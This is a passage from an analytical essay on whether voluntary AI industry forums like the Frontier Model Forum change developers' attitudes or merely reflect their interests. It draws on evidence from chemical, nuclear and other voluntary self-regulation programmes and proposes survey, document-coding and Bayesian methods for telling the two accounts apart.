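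*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary programmes dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking much tougher environmental rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. Developers that want to prevent a law therefore have reason to recruit every other developer, including the least careful, while those that want to stand out have reason to exclude the least careful.

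If companies make pledges to forestall legislation, an outsider would see them pledge when legislators threaten to act and lose enthusiasm when the threat recedes. But a pledge made when no legislation is threatened doesn't show that the signers had a nobler motive. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* points out that companies quite often join government-sponsored voluntary schemes when there is no strong threat, so they must sometimes benefit in other ways.

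### A pledge to slow down

A company gives up much less by promising to test a model for a few more weeks than by promising to develop AI more slowly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how fast self-interested companies would choose to develop AI. Three identical companies start with AI that can automate the engineering side of machine learning and race to build AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. A company that moves faster has a better chance of winning a commercial prize but adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy the value of all three.

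Gan takes the main numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats them as illustrations. At full speed, the companies use 50% of their computing power for capability research, the race lasts 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Gan sets the strength of the competition for the prize so that companies acting alone will choose the 50% figure, rather than deriving it from the model.

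The result turns on when a company would accept one more month of delay. If the three decided together, they would accept it whenever it reduced the accumulated danger by at least 0.25%, which is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits. A company that decides alone counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and it also loses ground to its rivals. It accepts the delay only if the reduction is at least

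N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of companies, r is the discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. With three companies, a rate of 0.25%, a κ of 0.075 and a π of one half, this comes to 8.25%, or 33 times the joint figure.

If all three companies followed the rule that is best for them jointly, they would use 0.06% of their computing power for capability research, the race would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would be about 6%. A voluntary pledge to follow that rule would not hold, because each company would gain by speeding up again. If one company kept the pledge, the others would cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one a binding rule achieves. Gan also runs the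 model with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed. The binding rule then lowers it to 3.8%, so there is less to gain from coordination, but companies left to themselves still race. He expects that the White House accord of September 2026 will not slow development, because it lets each company set its own speed.

Gan assumes that each company pursues only its own payoff, so the model shows what a pledge would achieve if the self-interest account is right, not whether it is right. The companies also choose one research share and keep it throughout, so none can respond to a rival's cheating by speeding up too. In the tariff example that Downs and colleagues use, governments can retaliate, which lets a modest agreement survive. The conclusion that a pledge on speed would collapse is therefore more convincing when signers cannot see what the others are doing than when monitoring is good.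 The model also fixes the amount of safety research, although in practice companies could respond to danger by doing more of it.

### When a developer learns that a risk is larger

A defender of the forums can reply that the self-interest account assumes companies already know what is good for them. A developer that cares only about profit might think its next model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a disaster that would cost it $2 billion, and that three weeks of outside testing would prevent this. The expected loss is $2 million, but a three-week delay costs $10 million, so the developer refuses to test.

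Then a virologist at a forum meeting convinces the company's delegate, who takes the evidence home, and the leaders now put the chance at one in 100. The expected loss rises to $20 million, while a three-week delay still costs $10 million, so the company starts testing and tells legislators that others should do the same. It still wants only profit. In a case like this, the self-interest and socialisation accounts overlap, because the company did what was profitable after an argument at a meeting persuaded its leaders.

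Even Downs and colleagues, who strongly emphasize enforcement, accept that changes in ideas matter. They write that new ideas, together with changes in technology, prices and domestic politics, have done more for international cooperation than all attempts to enforce agreements and settle disputes. But they caution that nobody knows much about how to change ideas on purpose.

The two accounts can still differ on whether the meeting was necessary, since the evidence might have reached the developer anyway. It is also hard to say when a forum's influence begins. Von Stein imagines leaders who convert to the IMF's economic thinking, lift their restrictions and sign Article VIII about four years later. She treats that conversion as selection because it came before the signature. But the IMF consulted its members every year and urged them to lift restrictions long before it asked them to sign,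 so it may have helped to convert them. Similarly, a developer's staff might attend a forum's workshops as guests and come away convinced. If the developer joined two years later, it would look in the data like a company that had always agreed.

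## What evidence would tell the two accounts apart

Suppose a developer joins a forum and six months later starts sending its models to outside testers. Its leaders may have changed their minds at the meetings, or a large customer may have begun asking for test results. Evidence helps us choose between the two accounts only if it is more likely under one than the other. The table compares what each account predicts.

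| Evidence | If taking part changes attitudes | If interests decide | Where both predict the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of change | Change follows the meetings and starts with the people who attend | Change comes before joining, or when a customer, competitor or law alters the payoff | Change follows joining, but a new law arrives in the same month |
| Private and public statements | People give the same reasons to colleagues as to legislators | Public statements become warmer while private ones stay as they were | A company that always favoured the measure says so everywhere |
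| Costly rules | Members accept some rules that cost them more than they gain | Members accept rules that they already follow, that pay for themselves, or that avert a worse law | Members accept cheap rules |
| Persistence | The practice continues after the company leaves or outside pressure ends | The practice lapses | The practice continues because the company has already hired the staff |
| Splits between members | Positions converge even where businesses differ | Companies that give models away oppose rules that companies selling access support | Companies with similar businesses agree |
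| Dropped questions | The forum takes up some questions that embarrass its members | Questions with expensive answers disappear | A question disappears because competition law makes it risky to discuss |

Several of these predictions depend on how much a rule burdens each member. Researchers should write down that burden before finding out who accepted the rule, because afterwards they can nearly always think of some advantage a company might have expected.

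Evidence on whether members' views persist after they leave a forum would be especially useful, but there is little because the Frontier Model Forum had lost no members by March 2026. For now, researchers would have to study delegates who change jobs, or companies that governments have stopped pressuring.

Hooghe suggests a more general test, which is whether people's preferences change when their material incentives do. If hospitals stop asking for outside test results and a developer's leaders lose interest in testing the same month, they probably supported it for financial reasons. If they still want the tests, they have probably adopted the norm. But this test can miss a change of belief, because leaders who learned at a forum that testing prevents expensive withdrawals would also lose interest if withdrawals became cheap.

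It also helps to explain each case both ways before choosing. *Getting Socialized to Build Bridges* (2005) does this with a set of studies of European institutions, and calls it "double interpretation". In the example above, a researcher would first write the history in which a virologist convinced the delegate, then the one in which the delegate acted because of a customer's contract. The two histories imply different documents, meetings and dates, which the researcher can then look for.

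### Weighing the evidence

Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, shows how far a piece of evidence should change someone's opinion:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if socialisation is right ÷ probability of the evidence if self-interest is right)

The example below is illustrative. Nobody has measured these probabilities, and the starting odds are even.

| Finding | Probability under socialisation | Probability under self-interest | Odds for socialisation afterwards |
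|---|---|---|---|
| Members outscore non-members on safety | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 to 1 |
| A company keeps a costly commitment after leaving the forum | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 to 1 |
| Members split along business lines over a proposed law | 0.2 | 0.7 | about 1.4 to 1 |

The gap in scores doesn't favour either account, because a selection effect would be just as likely to produce it. The commitment strongly favours socialisation because, although it has only an even chance of occurring under that account, it is much less likely under self-interest. The split offsets most of that evidence, leaving odds of 1.4 to 1, or a probability of about 59%. Someone who began undecided would still be close to undecided.

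Fairfield and Charman (2015), in *Formal Bayesian Process Tracing*, explain how to apply the rule to process tracing, the use of interviews, documents and other evidence to work out why a particular event happened. They recommend measuring the strength of evidence in decibels, as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. They suggest treating about 30 decibels, or odds of 1,000 to 1, as decisive, and cite an estimate that people can't reliably judge differences in belief smaller than about one decibel. The kept commitment provides 7 decibels of evidence for socialisation and the split provides 5.4 against it, which leaves about 1.5, so the three findings together are very weak evidence.

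The result also depends on the reader's starting odds. Someone who initially thought self-interest four times as likely as socialisation would finish with a 26% probability for socialisation, and someone who started with the opposite odds would finish at 85%. A researcher can avoid some of this disagreement by publishing the probabilities for each finding and letting readers supply their own starting odds.

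Related evidence is easy to count twice. Suppose a delegate tells an interviewer that a meeting changed her mind, and a newspaper has already reported the same story. She may have been the reporter's source, in which case the interview adds little to the article. Fairfield and Charman therefore ask how likely each new piece of evidence is given everything already counted. Researchers can count the evidence in any order if they do this at each step.

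Both accounts may also be partly right. Fairfield and Charman discuss Latin American presidents who abandoned promises to protect domestic industry, either to serve voters or to profit from corruption. They suggest separating five possibilities, ranging from mainly one motive to mainly the other. A study of forums needs at least a third, mixed account, in which meetings change some beliefs but interests decide the expensive questions. Suppose the mixed account gives the three findings probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, and each account starts with a probability of one third. The findings then raise the mixed account to 54% and lower socialisation to 27% and self-interest to 19%. Socialisation is still 1.4 times as likely as self-interest, but the earlier figure of 59% assumed there was no third possibility.

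All these figures are uncertain. If the probability of keeping the commitment under self-interest were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the first calculation would give 42% instead of 59%. Fairfield and Charman acknowledge that quantifying this kind of evidence is quite arbitrary, and Bennett, in *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation*, concludes that using Bayes' rule explicitly is promising but not yet proven to improve researchers' conclusions. Here, the rule is mainly useful for showing exactly where two people disagree. If one thinks companies rarely keep expensive promises without a reward and the other thinks they often do so out of inertia, they can look for evidence on that question.

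### Surveying staff before and after they attend

The most direct study would ask the same people the same questions over several years. A university team would recruit staff about to join a forum's working groups, colleagues in similar jobs who will not attend, and the executives who set launch dates. It would survey everyone before the first meeting, again after six and 18 months, and once more after a delegate hands over to a successor. The team could not survey the Frontier Model Forum's current members before they joined, so it would have to begin with new delegates and any developer considering membership.

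Nearly everyone will agree that safety matters, so the survey should measure what people want by asking what they would sacrifice for it, such as how many weeks they would delay a launch for outside testing if no competitor did the same. To measure what they believe, it could ask for the probability that the company's next model would help a beginner make a pathogen. The survey should also cover a subject that the forum does not discuss, such as copyright. If attendees' views on copyright change as much as their views on safety, the meetings are probably not the cause.

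Suppose, with invented numbers, that attendees would accept a delay of two weeks at first and four weeks after 18 months, while their colleagues go from two weeks to three. The forum's estimated effect is the attendees' extra one-week change. As Hooghe points out, selection affects where people start but doesn't show whether they change afterwards, so following the same people removes much of the selection problem. Some of it remains, because volunteers may already have been changing their minds. When a workshop has more applicants than places, the organisers could address this by drawing lots, and the team could survey both the winners and the losers.

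The team should also ask what happened in the meetings. For a study of European citizenship rules, Checkel interviewed 85 people, some twice. He asked those who had been in small meetings to rank coercion, bargaining, copying and persuasion as descriptions of what happened there. He then compared their answers with the press, specialist publications and confidential documents. He reasoned that someone who only pretends to have been persuaded will probably give different reasons in different settings, and that someone who merely copied will have few reasons to give.

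Delegates may still give their company's position instead of their own, particularly if they fear a court could order the release of their answers. The university should keep the names and publish no results for groups so small that readers could identify a member. It therefore couldn't report separately on the Forum's operating board, since each company has only one seat.

Getting enough answers would be hard. Hooghe handed out her first questionnaire after personal interviews. She sent the second mainly by post, and fewer officials responded, even after she travelled to Brussels and had 15 of them fill in the form in front of her. If a forum's 60 delegates responded at her two rates, about 50% and 40%, and answering the first round did not affect the chance of answering the second, only 12 would complete both. One official covered Hooghe's questionnaire with criticisms and answered none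 of the questions, so the team should also conduct interviews.

A delegate who comes home convinced may also convince colleagues in the comparison group, which would shrink the difference between delegates and colleagues and could hide the forum's effect. Recording who works closely with whom would help, as would surveying a company outside the forum.

### Coding what companies tell governments

Companies' submissions to government are public, dated and often several years old, so researchers can use them without having planned the study in advance. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) show how to collect them. They found 40 requests for comment on AI from American federal agencies that led to a government response, and used freedom-of-information requests to obtain comments that agencies had not published. They kept 2,664 of 13,698 comments after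 removing very short attachments, files without readable text and near-identical letters from mass campaigns.

Tran and colleagues studied the evidence that commenters cite but did not record which policies the commenters support, so a study of attitudes would have to add that. The researcher would list perhaps ten specific measures, such as compulsory outside testing, reporting of accidents and legal liability for harm, and score each submission on each measure from −2 for firm opposition to +2 for firm support. Silence should be coded separately, because never mentioning liability is not the same as being neutral about it. The coders should also record the reason a company gives, and whether the measure would burden that company or mainly its competitors.

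At least two people should score every text without seeing the company's name or the date, and the researcher should report how often they agree. A language model could do some of the scoring once people have scored a sample by hand. Tran and colleagues labelled 4,813 passages in 101 comments and used them to check their software. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, warn that commercial models' assessments of AI legislation vary with the prompt and the model, so the researcher should publish the scoring guide and use one version of the model throughout. Their own instrument scores how strongly a text emphasises five goals, including safety and national security. Emphasis is different from support, since a company can write at length about safety while opposing every safety rule.

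The next step would be to test whether a company's score rises after it joins, and by more than the scores of non-members answering the same request. In their statistical models, Tran and colleagues give each organisation and each request its own baseline. In a study of positions, the organisation baselines would account for some companies always sounding more cautious than others, and the request baselines would account for the agency's questions and the politics of the time.

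Companies write for whoever is in office. The Trump administration withdrew a Biden-era memorandum on scientific evidence and issued its own order on the subject, and a company might change its vocabulary to match without changing its views. If members and non-members all change their language in the same month, they are probably responding to the government. If only members do, the forum may be responsible, although its members are also larger than most developers and may have more to gain from pleasing the government.

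A company can also leave unwelcome arguments to a trade association. After adjusting for length, Tran and colleagues found that associations cited legal sources at 3.3 times the rate of individual businesses, which they interpret as a possible division of labour. The researcher should therefore code submissions from the associations each company belongs to, along with the company's letters to state legislators. Even if all six members answered all 40 federal requests, they would produce only 240 submissions, and the real number is bound to be lower. The study would also measure only stated positions, so the researcher would still need the confidential survey to find out whether those positions were sincere.

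### Comparing early and late joiners

Another test is to compare companies that joined at different times. The Frontier Model Forum's four founders were members for ten months before Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. If membership changes conduct, the founders' conduct should have improved more than Amazon's and Meta's during those ten months, and the gap should have begun to narrow after the two joined.

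To test this, a researcher would list every major model that the six companies and several non-members have released since the start of 2022. For each model, the researcher would record whether outsiders tested it before release, how many days they had, whether the company published the results, and whether it delayed the launch. The researcher would then compare how much each group changed in each period. If Amazon and Meta improved mainly in the months before they joined, selection would be the better explanation, unless they were changing to meet the entry conditions.

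Each joining date coincides with a major pledge, either the White House commitments in July 2023 or the Seoul commitments in May 2024. A sharp change in either month could therefore have come from the pledge, the forum, or the political pressure behind both. Non-members that signed the same pledge are the best available comparison. The founders are also awkward to study because they designed the forum and probably chose norms they already held.

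The White House commitments provide a larger sample, since 15 companies signed them in two rounds. But the rounds were only two months apart and signers had no regular meetings, so any difference between the two groups would be better evidence about pledges than about forums. Starting to collect data now on developers that might later join the Frontier Model Forum would be more useful. Hooghe suggests comparing people who join an organisation with eligible people who do not apply, and successful applicants with rejected ones. The equivalent comparison groups would be developers that meet the forum's entry conditions but do not apply, and any that it rejects.

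### What six companies can show

Even a perfect result from the six members would be statistically weak. If Amazon and Meta both changed more than any of the four founders, the probability of this happening by chance would be one in 15, or about 7%, because there are 15 ways to choose two companies out of six. No result based on ranking these companies could meet the usual 5% standard.

Questioning more staff at each company adds less information than the number of answers suggests, because colleagues influence one another and share an employer. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of answers from each company and ρ is the correlation between colleagues' answers. With 20 answers from each of six companies and a correlation of 0.3, the 120 answers provide about as much information about differences between companies as 18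 independent ones would. Comparing attendees with colleagues at the same company avoids part of this loss.

Detailed evidence about one decision can be more informative than another average. Fairfield and Charman note that Bayes' rule works with few cases and with a different mix of evidence for each. Suppose a researcher finds a memo in which a developer approves outside testing to win a hospital contract, dated a month before the forum's first workshop on such testing. If the chance of finding this memo is 30% under self-interest and 1% under socialisation, finding it multiplies the odds in favour of self-interest by 30. These numbers are again invented, and the memo would tell us about only one company. Checkel was similarly cautious about his own two cases, Germany and Ukraine, presenting them as a check on whether his ideas were plausible rather than as a rigorous test.

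### Coding an agenda

Surveys and submissions show opinions on questions somebody has asked. They can miss non-decisions, where a question never comes up, so nobody has to vote against it. To find non-decisions, a researcher needs a list of questions a forum could have discussed. The political scientist Matthew Crenson similarly needed cities with dirty air to study why some never debated pollution.

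Coders first go through what each member company says on its own, in its safety framework, research papers, submissions and executives' speeches. They write each issue as a question, such as "Should a developer delay a release if outside testers have not finished?", and note who raised it, when, and what each member would stand to lose from the likely answer. They then make a second list, in the same form, of the questions in the forum's reports, workstreams and calls for research proposals.

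Matching the lists requires care because a forum may take up a subject but change the question. "How should a developer document its decision to release?" concerns the same launch as the question about delay, but members give up much less by answering it. Coders should mark it as a changed question, not a match. To avoid treating every stray remark as a suppressed issue, they could count a question as missing only if at least two members raised it separately, it falls within the forum's stated purpose, and the forum has published nothing on it for two years.

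Suppose 12 questions pass the first two tests, eight with expensive answers and four with cheap ones, and the forum takes up two of the expensive questions and three of the cheap ones. Those rates, 25% and 75%, suggest self-interest. But with so few questions, at least three of the cheap ones would be among the five chosen about 15% of the time even if cost made no difference. Evidence for socialisation would be a question that no member had raised alone appearing first in the forum's work and later in the members' own safety frameworks, including those of companies for which the answer is expensive.

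For a third list, the researcher compares successive versions of a document line by line and records each question, promise or requirement that someone removed, weakened or made optional. The Frontier Model Forum's jailbreak scheme would be a convenient place to start, since the Forum asked for comments on it and researchers can compare any revised version with the original. Earlier drafts would reveal more, but only the members have seen them.

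A deletion alone doesn't show why the members dropped the question. They may have lacked the expertise, their lawyers may have worried about competition law, or another body may already have been working on it. Minutes or interviews could show who asked for the change and what reason they gave. If the company with the most to lose objected and the others gave way without discussing the risk, the deletion counts towards the self-interest account. If that company objected at first but agreed to keep the question after hearing the evidence, that counts towards socialisation. A researcher who saw only the final document wouldn't know about the objection.

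## What earlier industry bodies did to their members

Other industries have run voluntary programmes since the 1980s, and researchers have followed members and comparable non-members for a decade or more. The American chemical industry has the best records because the government collects pollution figures from its larger plants, whether or not their owners join a programme.

### Responsible Care and pollution

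In 1984 a chemical leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. The industry's trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which it made a condition of membership. In a case study, Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop describe the programme as an attempt to fundamentally change corporate culture.

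Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but gave each company wide discretion. One code required members to keep reducing waste without giving an amount, so a company could comply by redesigning a production line or by using less paper in its offices. Chief executives signed an annual self-assessment. The association offered help to members that made slow progress, and it expelled no members.

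King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested two opposing predictions. If shame, new norms and sharing good practice work without penalties, members should clean up faster than non-members. If companies join to hide behind the programme's reputation, members should clean up more slowly. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted the same as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each plant by the difference between its actual emissions and those predicted from its size and line of business.

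Members were larger and better known than other chemical companies, and they polluted more than companies of similar size and type. This is the opposite of the invented 30-day forum, where the most careful developers joined. A company that pollutes heavily has more to gain from the programme's reputation and technical advice. King and Lenox concede that members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

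From 1990 to 1996, members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but few companies joined or left in those years, so this test rested on few cases. Emissions from the whole industry fell by almost half over the decade. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have done more to improve non-members, perhaps by drawing critics' attention to them. If so, comparing members with non-members understates what Responsible Care achieved.

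Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate the effect of Responsible Care from the effect of companies choosing to join it. They needed something that makes a company more likely to join but does not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. One of their solutions was to use the circumstances of the company's other plants. Their working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical facing local pressure over a plant in New Jersey. That pressure may make Responsible Care more attractive to Dow as a whole, but it gives Dow no direct reason to cut pollution at a plant in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant's emissions change, the programme is a plausible cause.

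The study covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside it. Average pollution in the sample was falling by 4% a year, so an increase of that size would offset between three and four years of decline.

The exact figure is less certain than the absence of any benefit. The working paper, which covered 2,735 plants, found no average change in pollution per worker, and increases of 7% to 9% in only a few versions of the calculation. The method also assumes that a cleaner process at one plant doesn't make it cheaper to clean up the company's other plants. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger checked this statistically, but it remains a strong assumption about companies that joined a programme meant to spread good practice. Neither version of the paper shows members cutting pollution faster than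 they would have outside the programme.

### Accidents and audits

Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, or 69% of the total. When they instead matched members' plants with similar non-member plants, their estimate fell to 0.66 per 100. Even the lower estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

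A general change of values does not explain these results very well, because managers who had come to care more about the people living near their plants would presumably have reduced both accidents and routine pollution. An explosion wrecks the company's own equipment and gets into the newspapers, while routine emissions cost the company much less. Members may have taught one another how to prevent accidents they already wanted to prevent, which would have changed their beliefs but not their aims.

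The association later made outside audits compulsory, as Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, an early draft of their study. From 2005, independent auditors visited each member's headquarters and some of its plants, and members had to renew their certificates every three years. The auditors checked whether a company had a working system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but did not require any particular level of emissions.

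*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), the finished article by the same economists, compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Both studies could have missed small effects. A voluntary programme also had less left to improve, because laws and regulations covered 75% of the original Responsible Care activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988.

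### Sixteen companies, one code

Emissions, accidents and certificates are all conduct. Jennifer Howard, Jennifer Nash and John Ehrenfeld came closer to attitudes in 1995, when they studied 16 mid-sized chemical companies and interviewed people there about Responsible Care. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, describes the four types of company they found:

- drifters, which said that the programme had little effect on them beyond making them document what they already did;
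- promoters, which used it mainly to advertise their environmental record;
- adopters, which thought it a valuable tool and involved designers, product managers and marketing staff as well as environmental specialists;
- leaders, which spoke of a "whole new way of thinking" and whose senior managers took an active part.

The leaders are the best evidence from the chemical industry that a voluntary programme changed minds. But people at these companies believed their safety practices had been strong before Responsible Care, so the programme may have appealed most to managers who already half agreed with it. The interviews also took place about six years after the programme began, so they can't show what anyone thought in 1989.

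*Industry codes as agents of change* (Howard, Nash and Ehrenfeld, 1999) reports that the 16 chemical companies it studied adopted similar practices where they thought their image was at stake and continued to differ where they thought it was not. All 16 audited the carriers that transported their chemicals, and nearly all had more employees involved with local residents. Social influence explains this pattern better than persuasion does, because a manager convinced by an argument should also act on it in the parts of the plant that visitors never see.

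Nash objects that King and Lenox looked only at toxic releases and so missed relations with neighbours and supervision of distributors, the parts of Responsible Care that the interviews suggest worked best. This is a fair objection to calling the programme a failure, but it does little to show that the programme changed attitudes, because outsiders can see both activities.

### Distributors who expelled members

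Chemical manufacturers began to inspect the companies that stored and delivered their products, so a distributor with several suppliers had to satisfy a different set of inspectors for each. The distributors' trade association wanted a single audit to replace these inspections. In May 1998 its members voted to require on-site audits by an outside firm. Nine companies refused and lost their membership. Three others had lost theirs in 1995 for refusing to take part in an earlier check.

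Some manufacturers thought the audits still relied too much on paperwork. Eighteen of them paid for a closer inspection, in which someone described how a distributor actually unloaded hazardous chemicals from trucks, not whether it had a written procedure for doing so. Nash suggests that codes may work best when large, well-known companies impose them on the businesses they trade with, because a manufacturer can buy from or sell to someone else. She treats this as a hypothesis and calls for research on whether distributors became safer. The expulsions show only that an association can enforce its rules when its members' customers or suppliers insist on them.

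If each customer demanded a separate test, AI developers might likewise prefer a single audit by the forum, and they might expel a member that refused to take part.

### The nuclear operators' institute

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Joseph Rees's 1994 history, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes how nuclear safety was transformed after the accident and presents the industry's self-regulation as a surprising success. INPO uses several methods that might explain this success.

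In INPO's peer reviews, teams of experienced plant staff visit each site and compare what they find with good practice elsewhere. Jeff Place of INPO explains in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* that when reviewers find a serious enough gap, they document it and its causes, then work with the plant to close it. INPO also reports on accidents and near misses at one plant so that others can avoid them. The reviews may well change what plant managers believe, since a reviewer who has run a reactor can show them a fault they had stopped noticing.

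INPO also grades the plants, and its president discusses the grades with the industry's chief executives at a private meeting each year. A bad grade embarrasses an executive in front of peers whose respect he probably wants, and he can order repairs immediately. King and Lenox point out that news of a company's poor performance can embarrass it even when the news is shared only in private. The chemical association decided in June 2000 to rank its 191 members on parts of the code and circulate the list among them, but most of the data on its early years stop at or before 2001, so nobody knows what effect the ranking alone had.

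Insurance gives nuclear operators more reason to avoid a bad review from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Under the Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for nuclear accidents, operators share the cost of a large accident at any American plant. Devanney, a blogger who has little respect for government inspectors, says the operators effectively insure one another, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Membership is voluntary in law, but an operator that left would therefore probably have to close its reactors.

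The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, can order a plant to shut down. According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown. They also cite Rees's description of the NRC as a "gorilla in the closet". Competition law often restricts the penalties that members of other trade associations may impose on one another, but INPO can avoid this problem by reporting a member to the NRC instead of punishing it directly.

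Researchers cannot measure how much each of these contributed. Every American operator belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the government tightened its own rules in the years after the accident. In a working paper, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger describe the same problem in other concentrated industries, where nearly all companies adopt a programme at once.

The chemical companies in Responsible Care also had meetings, technical advice and some embarrassment, and later had auditors. Unlike the nuclear operators, they did not insure one another, and their association did not routinely report laggards to a regulator that could close them down. This rough comparison suggests that insurance and the regulator mattered a great deal. In the nuclear industry, peer review probably found the faults, and the prospect of losing insurance or a licence gave chief executives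 a strong reason to pay for the repairs. But the two industries also differ in other ways. There were fewer nuclear operators, and regulation limited competition between them, so an operator lost little by helping another.

INPO's record is therefore weak evidence about attitudes, because operators facing these penalties would have repaired their plants whatever they believed. Before INPO first met, they had also all seen at Three Mile Island how serious a mistake could be. Rees does devote a chapter to what he calls "industrial morality", and people who spend years reviewing reactors may well acquire it.

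The next few years may provide a better test. Experts at a February 2026 discussion, summarised in the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator*, warned that recent developments had challenged the NRC's independence. They suggested that INPO could publicly support a strong regulator. INPO and the NRC still work closely together, and in May 2026 they jointly published *The United States of America Tenth National Report* on nuclear safety. If the NRC became less willing to close plants and INPO's reviews stayed as strict as before, that would be evidence that operators had adopted the norm. Insurance would still give operators a financial reason to be careful, but a weaker one than insurance and the threat of closure combined.

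### Programmes with and without auditors

ISO 14001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its effects on the environment. Outside auditors check the management system, but the standard sets no limits on pollution. In a 2005 study of about 3,700 American facilities, Potoski and Prakash found that joining the programme improved compliance with government regulations. However, government inspectors could already punish violations, and a system for tracking legal duties helps a company avoid fines whatever its managers think of the environment.

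Research on emissions is more mixed. Vidovic and colleagues give most weight to a second 2005 study by Potoski and Prakash and a 2006 study by Toffel, which both found that certified facilities cut pollution more than uncertified ones. Another 2005 study, by King and others, found that certification showed outsiders that a company was trying to improve its management system but was not associated with lower emissions. Some early favourable studies relied on questionnaires, probably filled in by the people who had decided to seek certification.

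The chemical association modelled Responsible Care's compulsory audits on ISO 14001, yet audits seem to have worked under ISO 14001 and not under Responsible Care. Selection may explain part of the difference. Factories choose whether to seek an ISO certificate, and well-run factories may do so more often, in ways that researchers cannot fully correct for. Responsible Care required certificates from all its members, including those that would never have volunteered. If this explanation is right, Responsible Care gives the better estimate of how an audit affects an unwilling company.

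America's ski resorts have had a voluntary environmental programme, Sustainable Slopes, since 2000. Rivera and de Leon reported in 2004 that participating resorts in the western states had lower environmental ratings from outside assessors than resorts that had not joined. Their follow-up with Koerber in 2006 found no association between participation and better environmental performance. Resorts rated themselves, and the programme had no outside auditors, specific standards or penalties. The low ratings do not prove that the programme made resorts worse, because those under the most pressure may have been the ones that joined.

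The United Nations Global Compact asks companies to support ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and to report on their progress. It can remove companies that fail to report, but it does not inspect its members. Berliner and Prakash (2015) followed almost 3,000 American companies from 2000 to 2010. Members did worse than non-members on fundamental aspects of performance that are costly to change, and improved only on more superficial ones. Outside ratings of companies are imprecise, and a firm that expects criticism has more reason to join. Still, a member that had adopted the principles as its own should have made at least some of the costly changes.

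### How AI forums compare

In the stronger programmes, outsiders or experienced peers inspect members, and somebody can penalise those that do badly. Andrew King reaches a similar view in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, and adds that effective programmes also have a place to negotiate new rules. An older Australian study, *Policing pollution*, argues that most companies may comply voluntarily only if someone compels the few that would otherwise take advantage of them. There are too few programmes to determine how much of each feature is necessary, but the Responsible Care audits suggest that inspection without much of a penalty achieves little.

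*From Principles to Rules* (2024) classifies the Frontier Model Forum and the Partnership on AI as forms of self-regulation. The table compares the Frontier Model Forum, the narrower of the two, with the chemical and nuclear programmes.

| Feature | Responsible Care before 2002 | INPO | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 130 to 160 companies in King and Lenox's data | All American nuclear operators | Six developers |
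| Competition between members | Ordinary commercial competition | Limited by government regulation | Intense |
| Inspection | Annual self-assessment; optional review from the mid-1990s | Regular visits by experienced plant staff | Applicants show how they review their models; no published programme of visits |
| Cost of doing badly | Pressure from other members and offers of help | Embarrassment, insurance trouble, possible referral to the regulator | Little beyond some reputation and access to information |
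| Shared cost of one member's accident | The industry's reputation | Reputation and a share of the damages | The industry's reputation |
| Regulator behind the body | None that enforced the codes | Can shut a plant | Federal review of models is voluntary |

The Frontier Model Forum resembles INPO mainly in its size. Its six members can know one another's work well, and none can easily go unnoticed. It is closer to early Responsible Care on inspection and penalties, although its entry conditions are meant to keep out the sort of poor performers that the chemical programme attracted.

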